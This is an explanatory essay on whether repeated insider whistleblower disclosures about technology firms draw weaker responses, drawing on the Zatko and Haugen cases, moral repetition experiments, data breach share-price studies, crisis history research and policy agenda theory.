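# Do Repeated Insider Disclosures About Technology Firms Lose Their Effect?

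## What counts as an insider disclosure and what counts as a response

Workers at technology firms sometimes reveal information their employers would rather keep private, such as weak security, harm to users or dangers that managers played down. They give documents to reporters, file complaints with regulators or testify to legislatures. The most famous is Frances Haugen, who left Facebook in 2021 with tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, but people at Twitter, Google and AI companies have made similar disclosures. The legal scholar Bloch-Wehba (2023) writes in *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing* that leaks have become lawmakers' "de facto source of crucial information" because the industry is so secretive.

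As the disclosures have multiplied, many observers have come to suspect that each new one gets less attention and leads to less action. One view is that repetition weakens the response because people get used to hearing that a firm misbehaves. Another is that the effects of disclosures add up until somebody with power acts. Others think the number of disclosures hardly matters, and that the outcome depends on what a disclosure contains and whether the conduct it describes may break a law that some body has the power to enforce. These views are harder to tell apart than they look, partly because people use "disclosure" and "response" to mean several different things.

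### The boundaries of the term

An insider disclosure is information about a firm's conduct or risks that the firm does not wish to publish and that a current or former worker gives to managers, a regulator, a legislature or the public. This definition is broader than the usual academic definition of whistleblowing. In *Organizational Dissidence*, the 1985 article behind the standard definition, Near and Miceli restrict the word to practices that are "illegal, immoral or illegitimate" and exclude workers who merely suggest improvements to something the firm is entitled to do. That restriction would be awkward here because an AI company engineer's warning about a danger is still a disclosure, even if the danger breaks no law and most colleagues consider it an acceptable risk.

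"Insider" here means an insider at the firm the disclosure is about. Christopher Wylie broke a nondisclosure agreement to tell the *Guardian* how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data. His story hurt Facebook badly, but he had worked for Cambridge Analytica, so he should not count as a Facebook insider.

### One disclosure from start to finish

Near and Miceli break the process into four decisions. A worker decides whether something is wrong and whether to report it. The organisation then decides whether to stop the reported activity and whether to punish the worker. If the organisation does nothing, the process can begin again outside it.

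Peiter Zatko's case went through nearly every stage. Zatko, a well-known hacker turned security expert, ran security at Twitter from November 2020 until the company fired him in January 2022. In testimony released by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2022), he said he found ten years of overdue critical security problems when he arrived. He said he told the company's top leadership repeatedly and turned to government agencies only after "my reports went unheeded".

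Most disclosures go no further than that internal stage. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, studied the case notes of a British advice line for workers with concerns. Of 868 people who had raised a concern at least once, 484 had raised it at least twice, 142 at least three times and 22 four times. Four-fifths of these attempts went to someone inside the organisation, most often a manager, and in the callers' view the most common result was no action. Public Concern at Work, the charity that ran the line, reported in *Whistleblowing the inside story* that the vast majority of people never take their concern outside.

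In July 2022 Zatko filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, and the Department of Justice, as Whistleblower Network News' *A company driven by crises* recounts. A report of suspected wrongdoing to a regulator is a tip, and any route that a firm or public body sets up to receive insider reports is a reporting channel. Which channel a worker picks depends largely on the law. The United States has no general statute protecting people who disclose wrongdoing, only what *Can Whistleblowing Save Tech?* (Bloch-Wehba, 2023) describes as a patchwork. Securities law offers the strongest protection, covering a worker who reports a possible violation to the SEC even if the agency never investigates. A worker worried about privacy or safety therefore has reason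 to present the problem as a claim that the firm misled its investors. The FTC's work is closer to privacy and safety, but it lacks the authority and staff to check systematically whether firms obey its orders. A tip can therefore stall because the agency that receives it lacks the right powers or enough staff to follow it up.

The *Washington Post* and CNN then published stories about the complaint on 23 August, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Peiter Zatko, the Twitter whistleblower, goes to Washington* (2022) notes, and three weeks later Zatko testified to the Senate committee. Scholars of Congress call this "fire alarm" oversight, in which legislators wait for somebody outside to raise the alarm instead of regularly monitoring companies themselves. Holding a hearing is much easier than passing a law. The Hill's *Four takeaways from the Twitter whistleblower hearing* reported fresh calls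 for bipartisan technology bills, which had already struggled to get through Congress before Zatko's complaint. Some disclosures do lead to laws. The Tech Worker Handbook gives the example of Chelsey Glasson, who brought a pregnancy discrimination case against Google and worked with a Washington State senator on a bill that became law in 2020. That bill was probably easier to pass because it was a state bill on a narrow subject.

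Disclosures can also lead to lawsuits. On the day of Zatko's testimony, investors sued Twitter, alleging that it had known about security problems and hidden them from its board. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse lists the case as dismissed in March 2024. A federal judge also dismissed a privacy case over WhatsApp because the complaint gave too little detail about what its whistleblowers knew, according to The Next Web's *Meta wins dismissal of WhatsApp privacy suit as judge questions whistleblower detail*. The judge let the plaintiffs try again and did not call the claims frivolous. Another route, often used against drug companies, is the qui tam suit, which a private person files on the US government's behalf for a share of the money recovered.

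### Five measures of response

Whether Zatko's disclosure got a strong response depends on which of five kinds of response one means. Attention is how many people notice, which researchers can approximate by counting articles, airtime or searches. Belief is how far people accept the claim as true, and moral judgment is how wrong they think the conduct is. Official action is what public bodies do, including hearings, inquiries, bills and new laws. Legal consequence is narrower and means the penalties, settlements and court orders that bind the firm.

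Different people produce these responses for different reasons, so there is no strong reason to expect them to rise and fall together. When Zatko testified, Elon Musk was in court trying to escape his agreement to buy Twitter, and hoped to show that the company had misstated its number of fake accounts. According to Fortune's *Twitter whistleblower Peiter Zatko trashed Parag Agrawal in Congress* (2022), the testimony was invaluable to senators who wanted tighter policing of large technology companies but gave Musk little he could use. The senators could use evidence of general incompetence, while Musk needed proof that Twitter had misstated that specific number.

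Repetition can lead the same people to believe a report of wrongdoing more and condemn the wrongdoing less. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron sent text messages with news headlines to 607 people in the United States over 15 days. Some headlines described invented corporate misdeeds, and some of these were sent many times. Participants then rated these and a set of new ones on scales from 0 to 100. Repeated headlines seemed truer, at 51.12 against 47.33 for new ones, and slightly less unethical, at 79.40 against 80.85. The shifts are small, and participants still rated the misdeeds as unethical on average. But whether repetition appears to strengthen or weaken the response depends on whether a researcher measures belief or moral judgment.

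Once nearly everybody believes that a firm is careless with personal data, another disclosure cannot persuade many more people, and editors may reasonably treat it as old news. But it may still contain the one dated email that an investigator needs, in which case the legal consequences grow even though the disclosure gets less attention.

### Three kinds of repetition

The participants in that experiment read the same words repeatedly. Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, had earlier run seven experiments that also used identical descriptions. Both studies found the moral repetition effect, in which people judge a wrongdoing less harshly after reading the same description of it several times. This is good evidence about how people respond to a viral story they see many times. Pillai and his co-authors expect the effect to hold for different descriptions of the same misdeed as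 well, but say this still needs testing.

A new disclosure about the same firm differs from a repeated one because it makes a claim the public has not heard before. This is the case if one worker reveals a privacy failure and, two years later, another reveals that managers hid a safety study. The firm's crisis history, meaning the earlier, similar failures that the public remembers, still carries over to the second disclosure. That memory might bore people, or it might equally make the new claim easier to believe and the firm harder to excuse. Experiments with identical headlines cannot show which of these effects occurs.

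A new disclosure may also concern a different firm in the same industry. The audience may then remember only a vague impression that technology companies behave badly, but firms remember more. Tech Policy Press' *The emerging tech PR template for attacking whistleblowers* compared Twitter's answer to Zatko with Meta's answer to Haugen a year earlier and found the same five elements in both. If such replies work, later disclosures could achieve less because companies have had practice at answering them, even if the public is not tired of the subject.

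Whether a disclosure counts as a repeat also depends on the recipient, because a worker may take an old complaint to someone who has not heard it before. Among the British callers, 16.1 per cent believed that their first attempt had led to a serious investigation, compared with 24.7 per cent for the second attempt, and regulators seemed less likely to ignore a concern that the worker had already raised elsewhere. The comparison is rough because it relies on the callers' own impressions and on small subsamples, and because people who try twice may have better cases than people who give up. Still, it doesn't fit a simple rule that repeating a complaint weakens it.

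### Marginal and cumulative response

Suppose a firm has four insider disclosures, and each produces some amount of one kind of response, such as newspaper articles, counted in tens. The marginal response is the amount that one more disclosure adds, and the cumulative response is the total for all disclosures so far.

| Disclosure | Marginal response | Cumulative response | Still remembered, if half fades before the next disclosure |
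|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 23 | 7.75 |

Each disclosure draws a smaller response than the one before, but the total response still rises. One person may say that the fourth disclosure "barely registered" and another that pressure on the firm has never been greater, and both may be describing the same four events. If a legislature acts once the total passes 18, the third disclosure triggers action even though it drew less than half the response of the first.

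The last column shows that the disagreement depends on how quickly earlier disclosures fade. It assumes that people forget half of what they remember between one disclosure and the next, so the remembered total peaks at the second disclosure and then declines. Attention probably fades in roughly this way, but a regulator's file of documents fades much more slowly, if at all. This is one reason disclosures could accumulate in an agency while they fade from the news.

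Response fatigue is a fall in response caused by repetition itself. The decline from 10 to 6, 4 and then 3 could also occur if the later insiders had weaker material, or if the fourth came forward in the week of an election. Showing fatigue requires comparing disclosures of similar strength that faced similar competition from other news, and real cases seldom allow this.

### Problems of measurement

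The cases available for study are not representative. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, warn that their sample, drawn from lists of notable whistleblowers, contains only successful and mostly famous cases. This bias is a particular problem for studying repetition, because later disclosures that go unnoticed never get onto such lists, and the cases that remain make repeated disclosures seem to keep their effect. The advice-line data are biased toward unresolved cases, since people whose managers fixed the problem had little reason to call. Regulators' figures do not correct for these biases. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and 47 people received awards, but awards are usually for tips from earlier years, so dividing awards by tips does not give a success rate.

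Disclosures from different years are also hard to compare. The investors' suit against Twitter took about eighteen months to reach a dismissal, and cases that end in a penalty often take longer. Anyone who compares a disclosure from 2022 with one from 2026 by the fines that followed will therefore find the recent one weaker, even if it eventually leads to the same result. Coverage of AI companies has also grown so much that a warning today can get more articles than a similar one three years ago and still make up a smaller share of what people read about AI.

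One outcome may also result from several disclosures. Vandekerckhove and Phillips quote a 1995 definition that counts whistleblowing as effective if the wrongdoing stops "at least partly because of whistleblowing" and within a reasonable time. "At least partly" is a sensible test for a single case but not much help with a series. If three workers come forward and the firm then pays a fine, giving each worker full credit counts the same fine three times. Giving all the credit to the last worker makes the first two disclosures look ineffective, although investigators may have opened the case because of them.

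## The view that each further disclosure gets less response

Pessimists about insider disclosures claim that a fourth insider with documents as good as the first one's would still achieve less, because the first three have changed the public, the press or the firm itself. Commentators say much the same about political scandals. The evidence is uneven. On public attention, it consists mostly of a fifty-year-old essay and some rough tests of it. There are good experiments on moral judgment, and many share-price studies on investors, though the share-price studies are less conclusive than they look.

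### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 Anthony Downs tried to explain why Americans had suddenly become interested in pollution and to predict how long their interest would last. He thought public concern about most domestic problems follows a sequence he called the issue-attention cycle, which has little to do with whether the problem is getting better or worse. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces his account of its five stages.

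In the pre-problem stage, something is badly wrong and a few experts may be alarmed, but most people haven't noticed. A dramatic event then alarms the public and brings what Downs calls "euphoric enthusiasm" about solving the problem quickly. In the third stage, people gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and that part of the problem comes from arrangements many of them benefit from. His example is smog from cars that millions of people want to keep driving. In the fourth stage, interest declines as some people get discouraged, others avoid thinking about the subject because they find it threatening, and others get bored. In the last, post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

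An insider disclosure is the kind of dramatic event that can start the second stage. An equally good disclosure in the fourth stage reaches people who already know about the problem and have begun to think that fixing it would mean giving something up. For example, many people who dislike how a social media company handles their data also use its free service every day.

Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, to come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and to offer nothing intrinsically exciting to look at. A backlog of overdue security fixes, like the one Zatko described at Twitter, fits this description well. An AI engineer's warning about a future catastrophe fits less well, because nobody has been hurt yet and, if the warning is right, the victims might not be a minority.

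It is less clear how much of the cycle counts as response fatigue. Boredom does, since it comes from hearing about the same thing again. But people also lose interest because a solution looks too expensive or because they turn to a newer issue, and both declines would happen even if no second insider came forward. Downs's theory therefore predicts that a disclosure's date matters at least as much as its place in a series, so a fourth insider who came forward during a new wave of alarm might get more response than the second.

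Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood pointed out that Downs relied on his own impressions, and they set out to test him in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985). They counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The environment, for example, had 67 per cent of its activity in the 1970s. But in the policy areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, and so had decades on both sides to compare, activity averaged 66 per cent higher after the peak than before it. This is a crude measure, because a reorganised bureau may keep doing what it did before. Still, the result is consistent with a part of Downs's argument that pessimists tend to leave out. He expected problems that had been through the cycle to keep a higher average level of attention and public effort than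 problems nobody had yet discovered.

Opinion polls on pollution give another reason for caution. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* describes how Americans largely stopped naming pollution when pollsters asked for the biggest problems, while support for environmental protection held up. Judging the public's response by what was on people's minds would have led to the mistaken conclusion that they had stopped caring, when politicians could still draw on their support.

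### The news media's preference for novelty

Downs blamed part of the decline on how the media work. By the time the public tires of one issue, another is usually entering the stage of alarmed discovery, and its novelty attracts more interest. Editors who already regard a charge as old news will give a later insider less space unless the new claim is more specific or more serious.

Reporters' preference for novelty can also hurt a later insider. Meadows (1995) described a journalistic cycle in which reporters discover something "new", exaggerate it and then, once everyone is frightened, look for doubters. By then, the new story about an old scandal is that people overreacted to it. If she was right, a late disclosure might get plenty of coverage, but from reporters who now want to write about whether the critics have gone too far, a change that a count of articles would not show.

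Both accounts are plausible, but they rest on observation of the press rather than a comparison of similar disclosures, so we can't tell from them how much an editor's threshold rises with each insider.

### The moral repetition experiments

Researchers can isolate the effect of repetition in experiments, where they control the material, but not in real scandals. In Effron's original laboratory work, participants read about several wrongdoings repeatedly, with only minutes between readings, and rated them a few minutes later. Repetition lowered their ratings of how unethical the conduct was by about 3 points out of 100. It was unclear whether the effect would hold outside the laboratory, where days may pass between mentions of a scandal and people read about other things in between.

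Pillai and colleagues tested this in a text-message experiment. Each participant received five headlines a day, one every two hours, and replied to each with a rating of how interesting it was. Participants earned a small payment for replying, which gave them a reason to read the messages. The messages included eight invented misdeeds. Counting the final survey, participants saw two of them twice, two four times, two eight times and two sixteen times. The other headlines were true stories used as filler.

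Repetition lowered the unethicality ratings by about 1.4 points, roughly half as much as in the laboratory. The standardised effect is 0.12, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. Participants felt less angry about misdeeds they had read about before, which seems to explain most of the drop. In the researchers' statistical model, this accounts for 0.97 points, and a sense that the conduct was less unusual accounts for another 0.25. Such a model can't prove that anger was the cause, but the result suggests that fatigued people may mostly feel less strongly about conduct they still condemn, rather than decide that it is acceptable.

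The number of repetitions also mattered, but the effect of each further one shrank quickly. Pillai and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve in which unethicality after *n* views is 0.80 × ln(*n*) points lower than after one view. After sixteen views, the fall is about 2.2 points. Belief follows the same kind of curve upward, rising by 1.49 × ln(*n*) points.

| Times seen | Fall in unethicality (points out of 100) | Rise in belief (points out of 100) |
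|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

Each doubling in the number of views lowers the rating by 0.55 points. Going from one view to two therefore lowers it as much as going from eight to sixteen, and the sixteenth view alone lowers it by only 0.05. At this rate, the drop between the second reading and the sixth would be about 0.9 points, which is easy to miss. This probably explains why Effron had found no further softening between those readings.

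If insider disclosures followed the same pattern, the largest drop in response would come between the first and the second, and the tenth would get almost as much response as the ninth. That is a much milder decline than people usually mean when they say the public has gone numb.

That is a big assumption, though, because participants read about the same misdeed each time. Pillai and colleagues also replaced company names with descriptions such as "tech CEO", so participants could not build up an impression of a particular firm. In *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, Brady and Effron (2025) later ran five experiments with 3,939 participants, who saw each repeated misdeed reported by three different news outlets or individuals. They reasoned that this kind of repetition should dull people's feelings about the misdeed but also show them that it is notorious, which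 should make them judge it more harshly.

On balance, repetition usually dulled the response. The supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* describes an experiment in which 1,003 British participants saw headlines from different outlets, with three versions of the headline for each misdeed. Repeated misdeeds scored 68.65 and new ones 70.52. In another experiment, with 807 participants, different social media users appeared to share the identical headline, and the scores were 72.58 and 75.67. The difference was 1.9 points when the outlet and apparently the wording varied, and 3.1 points when only the person sharing the headline did. Comparing separate experiments gives only tentative evidence that the effect shrinks as the repeats become less alike. Two disclosures about different misconduct are less alike than the repeated headlines in either experiment.

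Notoriety can also stop repetition from softening moral judgment. When Brady and Effron told participants that each repeated misdeed had drawn over a million negative reactions, repetition still dulled participants' feelings but no longer lowered their condemnation. Front-page coverage and televised hearings provide the same sort of signal about a famous insider's disclosures. The moral repetition effect may therefore be weakest for the big disclosures that people worry about most, and stronger for stories that circulate widely without visible outrage.

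There is little reason to doubt that the basic effect is real. In *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025) reproduced a closely related effect, in which people condemn fake news less when they have seen it before. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted its design before the results were in. But these newer experiments do not establish how a company's past crises affect people's judgment of a different misdeed.

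The psychologist Molly Crockett's hypothesis of "outrage fatigue", proposed in *Moral outrage in the digital age*, comes closest to the popular worry. She suggested that constant exposure to outrageous news of all kinds could weaken outrage in general or make people more selective about what outrages them. General weakening would reduce the response to every later disclosure, whereas selectivity would mainly reduce the response to minor ones.

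### What investors do when a company is hacked again

Unlike insider disclosures, data breaches provide hundreds of similar events with known dates and a response measured in money. They are an imperfect substitute because a breach usually becomes news after a break-in rather than a worker's disclosure, and a share price reflects what investors expect the breach to cost the company, not how wrong they think it was. But if repetition weakens the response to any kind of event, the decline should be visible here.

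In an event study, researchers estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved around an announcement, given the movement of the market, and subtract that from how they actually moved. The difference is called the abnormal return. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, used this method on 776 news reports of attacks on US companies between 2012 and 2022. The average company lost 0.30 per cent over three days, or about $619 million for companies of this size. Companies attacked for the first time lost 0.79 per cent, while those attacked before lost 0.14 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

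This finding best fits the pessimistic view, but it is uncertain. The two figures have wide margins of error. Dividing the gap between them by its combined standard error gives a t-value of roughly 1.8, a little below the usual threshold of 1.96, and that calculation treats repeated attacks on one company as unrelated. Some of the apparent fatigue could also be an effect of company size. Companies with many reported attacks are probably the biggest ones, since big companies attract more hackers and reporters. For attacks that prominent outlets covered, Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found a loss of 0.79 per cent at smaller companies and 0.06 per cent at larger ones.

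An earlier study avoids the problem of size by comparing each company with itself. *The Impact Of Repeated Data Breach Events On Organisations' Market Value*, by Schatz and Bashroush, covers 25 organisations with two breaches each. Over five days, the companies lost 2.38 per cent on average after the earlier breach and 0.16 per cent after the later one. Excluding one hotel company that fell by 22 per cent reduces the first figure to 1.55 per cent. The difference between the two breaches was not significant (p = 0.074), so this small study gives only weak support to the view that later disclosures get less response. The abstract could easily give the opposite impression, because it describes the evidence for a link between breaches and market value as strong enough "especially for recurring security breaches".

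Comparing a company's first and second breaches has a different problem, because the second always comes later. If investors were becoming less worried about breaches at all companies, the second would draw a smaller reaction even if nobody remembered the first. There is some sign of such a trend. *Do security breaches matter?* cites a 2004 study in which breached firms lost 2.1 per cent of their value within two days. Charoen and Khern-am-nuai (2024), in *Revisiting the (disappearing) cost of data breach disclosures*, found that breaches at S&P 500 companies between 2013 and 2021 drew a significantly weaker reaction than the older studies had reported.

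The decline is not steady, however. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali split their sample at June 2015, when the US government's personnel office announced a breach that exposed 22.1 million records. The average loss was 0.01 per cent before that date and 0.33 per cent after it. The first figure is uncertain because only 81 of the reports come from the earlier period, but if investors were simply growing numb, they should not have reacted more strongly after a very large breach. That breach seems to have led them to take the next ones more seriously, at least for a while.

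### Tired or better informed

Investors may react less to the second breach because they have tired of the subject, or because they have learned that a breach often costs little. The share-price data would look the same in either case, but what investors should do next depends on which explanation is right.

If learning is the explanation, the first reaction should look mistaken in hindsight, and it often does. The blogger Dissent (2018), in *Security Breaches Don't Affect Stock Price*, reports a comparison by Russell Lange and Eric Burger of breached companies with their peers. The breached companies did 1.13 per cent worse over the first three days, but by the fourteenth day they were 0.05 per cent ahead. Tosun, in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, also found a short-lived fall after companies' first hacks and used Google searches to trace it to a burst of investor attention. Investors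 who have seen a few such recoveries have good reason to react less to the next announcement.

If investors had merely stopped paying attention to bad news about data protection, they should also ignore it when it costs companies money. In the United Kingdom and Europe, Ford (2023) found only weak evidence that 45 breach announcements hurt share prices, but 25 announcements of fines under the GDPR, the European data protection law, came with an average fall of about 1 per cent over three days. The samples are small and the companies differ, so this is suggestive at best, but it is what one would expect if investors care about financial costs and have stopped treating a breach as a sign that a large one is coming.

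The response also seems to depend on how surprising the news is. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that companies with above-average scores for their data privacy policies lost about 1.5 percentage points more than other companies after an attack. Investors expected better of them. A company with several known breaches has no such reputation to lose, and investors learn less from news of another one. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali also offer another explanation, that companies win back investors' confidence by replacing managers and tightening their policies after a first attack. That may be true of some companies, although a second breach gives investors reason to doubt that the changes worked.

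On balance, the share-price evidence suggests that learning explains the weaker response better than boredom does. This is bad news for insiders, because a vivid new detail can revive a bored audience but won't move one that has correctly learned that misconduct rarely costs a company much, at least until misconduct costs more. Charoen and Khern-am-nuai similarly argue that, for breaches, market forces may not be an adequate deterrent and updated regulation may be necessary.

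### How firms adapt

Companies learn from repeated disclosures as well. The communication scholar Nirit Weiss-Blatt, writing in Tech Policy Press, listed the five elements that Twitter's answer to Zatko shared with Facebook's answer to Haugen:

1. The insider is spreading a "false narrative", and the documents lack their proper context.
2. It is frustrating to read coverage that distracts from the company's important work.
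3. The insider is a former employee whose word people should doubt.
4. Staff should expect more headlines and be proud of what they do.
5. The company will defend itself.

The charges of a false narrative and an unreliable former employee are meant to make people doubt the disclosure. The appeal to pride is aimed at current employees, some of whom may have similar documents and be wondering what to do with them. If it works, later disclosures will never happen, and the public won't see that they were prevented. Warning that more headlines are coming may also make the next story seem like part of a campaign, whatever is in it.

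In October 2021, Facebook entered what Weiss-Blatt calls its "no more apologies" phase and began to counter-attack. Twitter could use the same approach from the first day, but it may not have copied Facebook. Weiss-Blatt notes that crisis consultants recommend similar language in many industries. Two companies that hired such consultants would probably sound alike even if neither had read the other's statements.

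Insiders can also learn from earlier disclosures. Haugen and Zatko both worked with the nonprofit organisation Whistleblower Aid, and both combined complaints to regulators with interviews in leading news outlets. A worker who comes forward now can get help from people who have seen the standard rebuttal and can prepare for it, for instance by releasing a whole document so that it is harder for the firm to claim that context is missing. It is unclear whether insiders or firms gain more from this experience.

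There is also no evidence that the rebuttal works. Two companies used it, so their executives evidently thought it worthwhile, but Weiss-Blatt did not measure whether it made anyone believe Haugen or Zatko less. She doubts its power, citing Ifeoma Ozoma, who accused Pinterest of discrimination after working there. Ozoma's campaigning led to a California law that makes it easier for technology workers to speak out about discrimination. The day after Zatko came forward, news broke that the state's Civil Rights Department was investigating Pinterest and had contacted Ozoma as a possible witness. Investigators can question witnesses, so they have less need than newspaper readers to take either side's word. A rebuttal therefore probably does more to protect a company's reputation than to keep it out of legal trouble.

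## The view that disclosures add up until someone acts

A disclosure that changes nothing when it comes out may still matter years later, when a lawyer or a congressional aide goes back through the record. People who think disclosures accumulate expect this to happen often. They argue that a fourth insider can get less press coverage than the first and still achieve more, because by then many people half believe the story and the firm can no longer say that nobody warned it. They also expect long periods when nothing seems to happen, which makes their view hard to test.

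### Corroboration

A firm can dismiss a lone insider as mistaken or bitter, as Twitter tried to do with Zatko. This is harder when a second person from another team, who has never met the first, corroborates the claim.

A sceptical audience can respond more to a second disclosure than to the first, which is the opposite of fatigue. Suppose a senator sees a 10 per cent chance that a firm hid a safety problem, and thinks an insider is four times as likely to come forward with this claim if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each independent insider multiplies the odds by four. The senator's confidence rises from 10 per cent to 31 per cent after one insider, 64 per cent after two, 88 per cent after three and 97 per cent after four. The first insider adds 21 percentage points and the second adds 33. But the fourth adds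 only 9, so corroboration can't be the main reason a late disclosure matters.

The calculation also depends on the witnesses being independent. If the second insider has read the first one's story and mostly repeats it, the senator should multiply the odds by a number much closer to one. Multiplying them by 1.5 raises the senator's confidence from 31 per cent to only 40. The headline experiments found that repetition alone can make a claim seem truer, but a claim's familiarity isn't evidence for it. Former colleagues who share a lawyer and a set of documents probably fall somewhere between independent witnesses and witnesses who repeat each other.

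### Proof of knowledge

Fraud cases often depend on what a firm knew when it made a statement. Managers can plead ignorance if nobody warned them. They lose that defence if a dated memo shows that somebody did, and the memo is most damaging if they read it and did nothing. So a warning that managers ignored can become useful once somebody else reveals it. If one engineer wrote the memo in 2022 and another gave it to a regulator in 2025, the regulator would need both of them to show that the firm knew.

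In a large company, the relevant facts may be spread among people who never speak to each other. In its case against the tobacco industry, the U.S. Department of Justice (2005) argued that a company possesses the collective knowledge of its employees and agents, and that this knowledge can even establish unlawful intent. This was one side's argument in a lawsuit, and the department also argued that particular people at every company had intended to defraud. But where a court accepts the point about knowledge, warnings from separate departments add up, because each one counts toward what the company knew. Investors who sued Twitter found, however, that alleging a firm knew is not enough to win a case.

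### Crisis history and blame

The accumulation view also depends on the public holding a firm's bad record against it. The communication scholar Timothy Coombs built this idea into situational crisis communication theory, which advises firms on how to respond to a crisis based on how much blame they can expect. The theory draws on the psychologist Bernard Weiner's work on how people explain bad events. People blame a firm more if the cause of a crisis seems internal to the firm, within its control, and lasting. They therefore put little blame on a firm hit by a natural disaster, more on one that has a technical accident, and most on one that misbehaves deliberately.

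People blame a firm more for a failure when it has a history of similar ones. One server fault looks like bad luck, but a third suggests the firm doesn't maintain its servers. Coombs and his colleague Sherry Holladay call this the Velcro effect, because old failures stick to the firm. Coombs advises a firm with such a record to apologise or pay compensation even for an accident that a firm with a clean record could safely play down.

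Lee and Kim (2016), in *The buffering effect of industry-wide crisis history during crisis*, tested the idea on American undergraduates, with 235 complete responses. The students read about an invented online retailer, Anderson & Smith, whose server had exposed the personal data of a million customers. Beforehand, half read that the company had a history of significant data leaks, and half read that it had had one minor leak. Students who read about the worse record blamed the company more (an average of 5.52 against 4.87 on a scale from 1 to 7) and rated its reputation lower (2.99 against 3.68). They also saw the cause as more internal and more lasting, but not as significantly more controllable.

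The standardised effect on blame is 0.53, more than four times the size of the moral repetition effect in the text-message experiment and in the opposite direction. The two results are compatible because they concern different situations. People judge a misdeed slightly less harshly when they read about it again, but they judge a firm's next failure more harshly when they learn that the firm has failed before. A new insider disclosure about the same firm is more like the second situation. However, Lee and Kim's comparison mixes the number of past leaks with their seriousness, so the students may have reacted to how serious the leaks were rather than how many there were.

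In the same experiment, some students read that serious leaks were common among online retailers. Lee and Kim expected this to raise the blame on Anderson & Smith, but blame fell from 5.43 to 4.95. They suggest that the students blamed the structure of the industry instead. If so, a series of disclosures about several technology companies could make each company look less guilty, though it might also strengthen the case for a law that covers all of them.

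Hua, Wu and Niu (2026), in *No organization is an island*, found something similar in an experiment with 422 participants on companies affected by another organization's scandal. A company with similar crises in its own past had a better reputation among participants than one with dissimilar crises, apparently because the problem looked industry-wide. Participants also held companies less responsible when the past crises were older, so a bad record seems to do less harm as it ages.

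Other results are mixed. In follow-up tests from 2004, cited by Lee and Kim, Coombs himself found no relationship between crisis history, blame and reputation for a product recall caused by a technical error. *Crisis history tellers matter* (Eaddy and Jin, 2018), a study of 174 students, found that a bad history made people angrier when they heard about it from the news media, and that a good history did not make them more lenient. *Unearthing the Facets of Crisis History in Crisis Communication* (Eaddy, 2023) criticized researchers for treating crisis history as one-dimensional, and proposed a scale for measuring how salient a past crisis is to a particular person. This matters for insider disclosures because these experiments told people about the company's record just before asking for their judgment, whereas a newspaper reader may have forgotten it.

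### How the second 737 MAX crash changed the first

A later event can also change how people judge an earlier one. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines plane of the same model crashed, killing 157. Suspicion fell on a new anti-stall system that could push the nose down when a sensor gave false readings.

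Jong and Broekman (2021), in *Crisis history and hindsight*, compared reactions in the *New York Times* during the month after each crash. Of the 294 articles they found, 48 contained usable reactions from people such as pilots, regulators and victims' relatives. They rated each reaction as positive, neutral or negative towards Boeing. After the first crash, most of these people were neutral. Boeing said that it was confident in the plane's safety and that existing procedures told pilots what to do, and the US aviation regulator backed Boeing.

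After the second crash, reactions became mostly negative. People came to see the first crash as a disaster that Boeing could have prevented rather than an accident, and they held the company's earlier assurances against it. Relatives of the Lion Air victims returned to the news and said it was "absolutely inexcusable" that investigators had needed another crash to move quickly.

If insider disclosures work like this, part of the first one's effect appears only when the second is made, and anyone who measures the response before then will miss it. A firm that denies everything its first insider says also takes a risk, because a second insider can make the denial look dishonest.

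The comparison favours accumulation more than most disclosures would, though. A second fatal crash of the same model within five months is powerful physical evidence, while a second insider usually brings documents and testimony that the firm can dispute. Jong and Broekman also studied only one newspaper, whose reporters chose whom to quote. They could not observe how opinion about Lion Air would have changed if the second plane had landed safely. The investigation of the first crash might have turned people against Boeing anyway, but more slowly.

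### Why silence usually follows

Even if blame builds up, governments may not act on it for years. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain this with punctuated equilibrium, the idea that most policies stay nearly the same for long periods and then occasionally change a great deal in a short time (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, 2006).

The reason is that attention is scarce. A government handles thousands of issues at once by leaving each to a small community of officials, committee members and interest groups, who mostly make small adjustments. Congress as a whole and the president can consider only a few issues at a time. When an issue spreads beyond its specialist community, newcomers join in, the press covers it more, and each reaction encourages the next. In the late 1960s, for example, news coverage of crime, public worry about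 it and congressional hearings on it rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

Baumgartner and colleagues compare the process to dropping sand slowly on a pile. Most grains have no visible effect, and then one that is no heavier than the others sets off a landslide. On this account, silence normally follows a disclosure and is little evidence of whether pressure is building.

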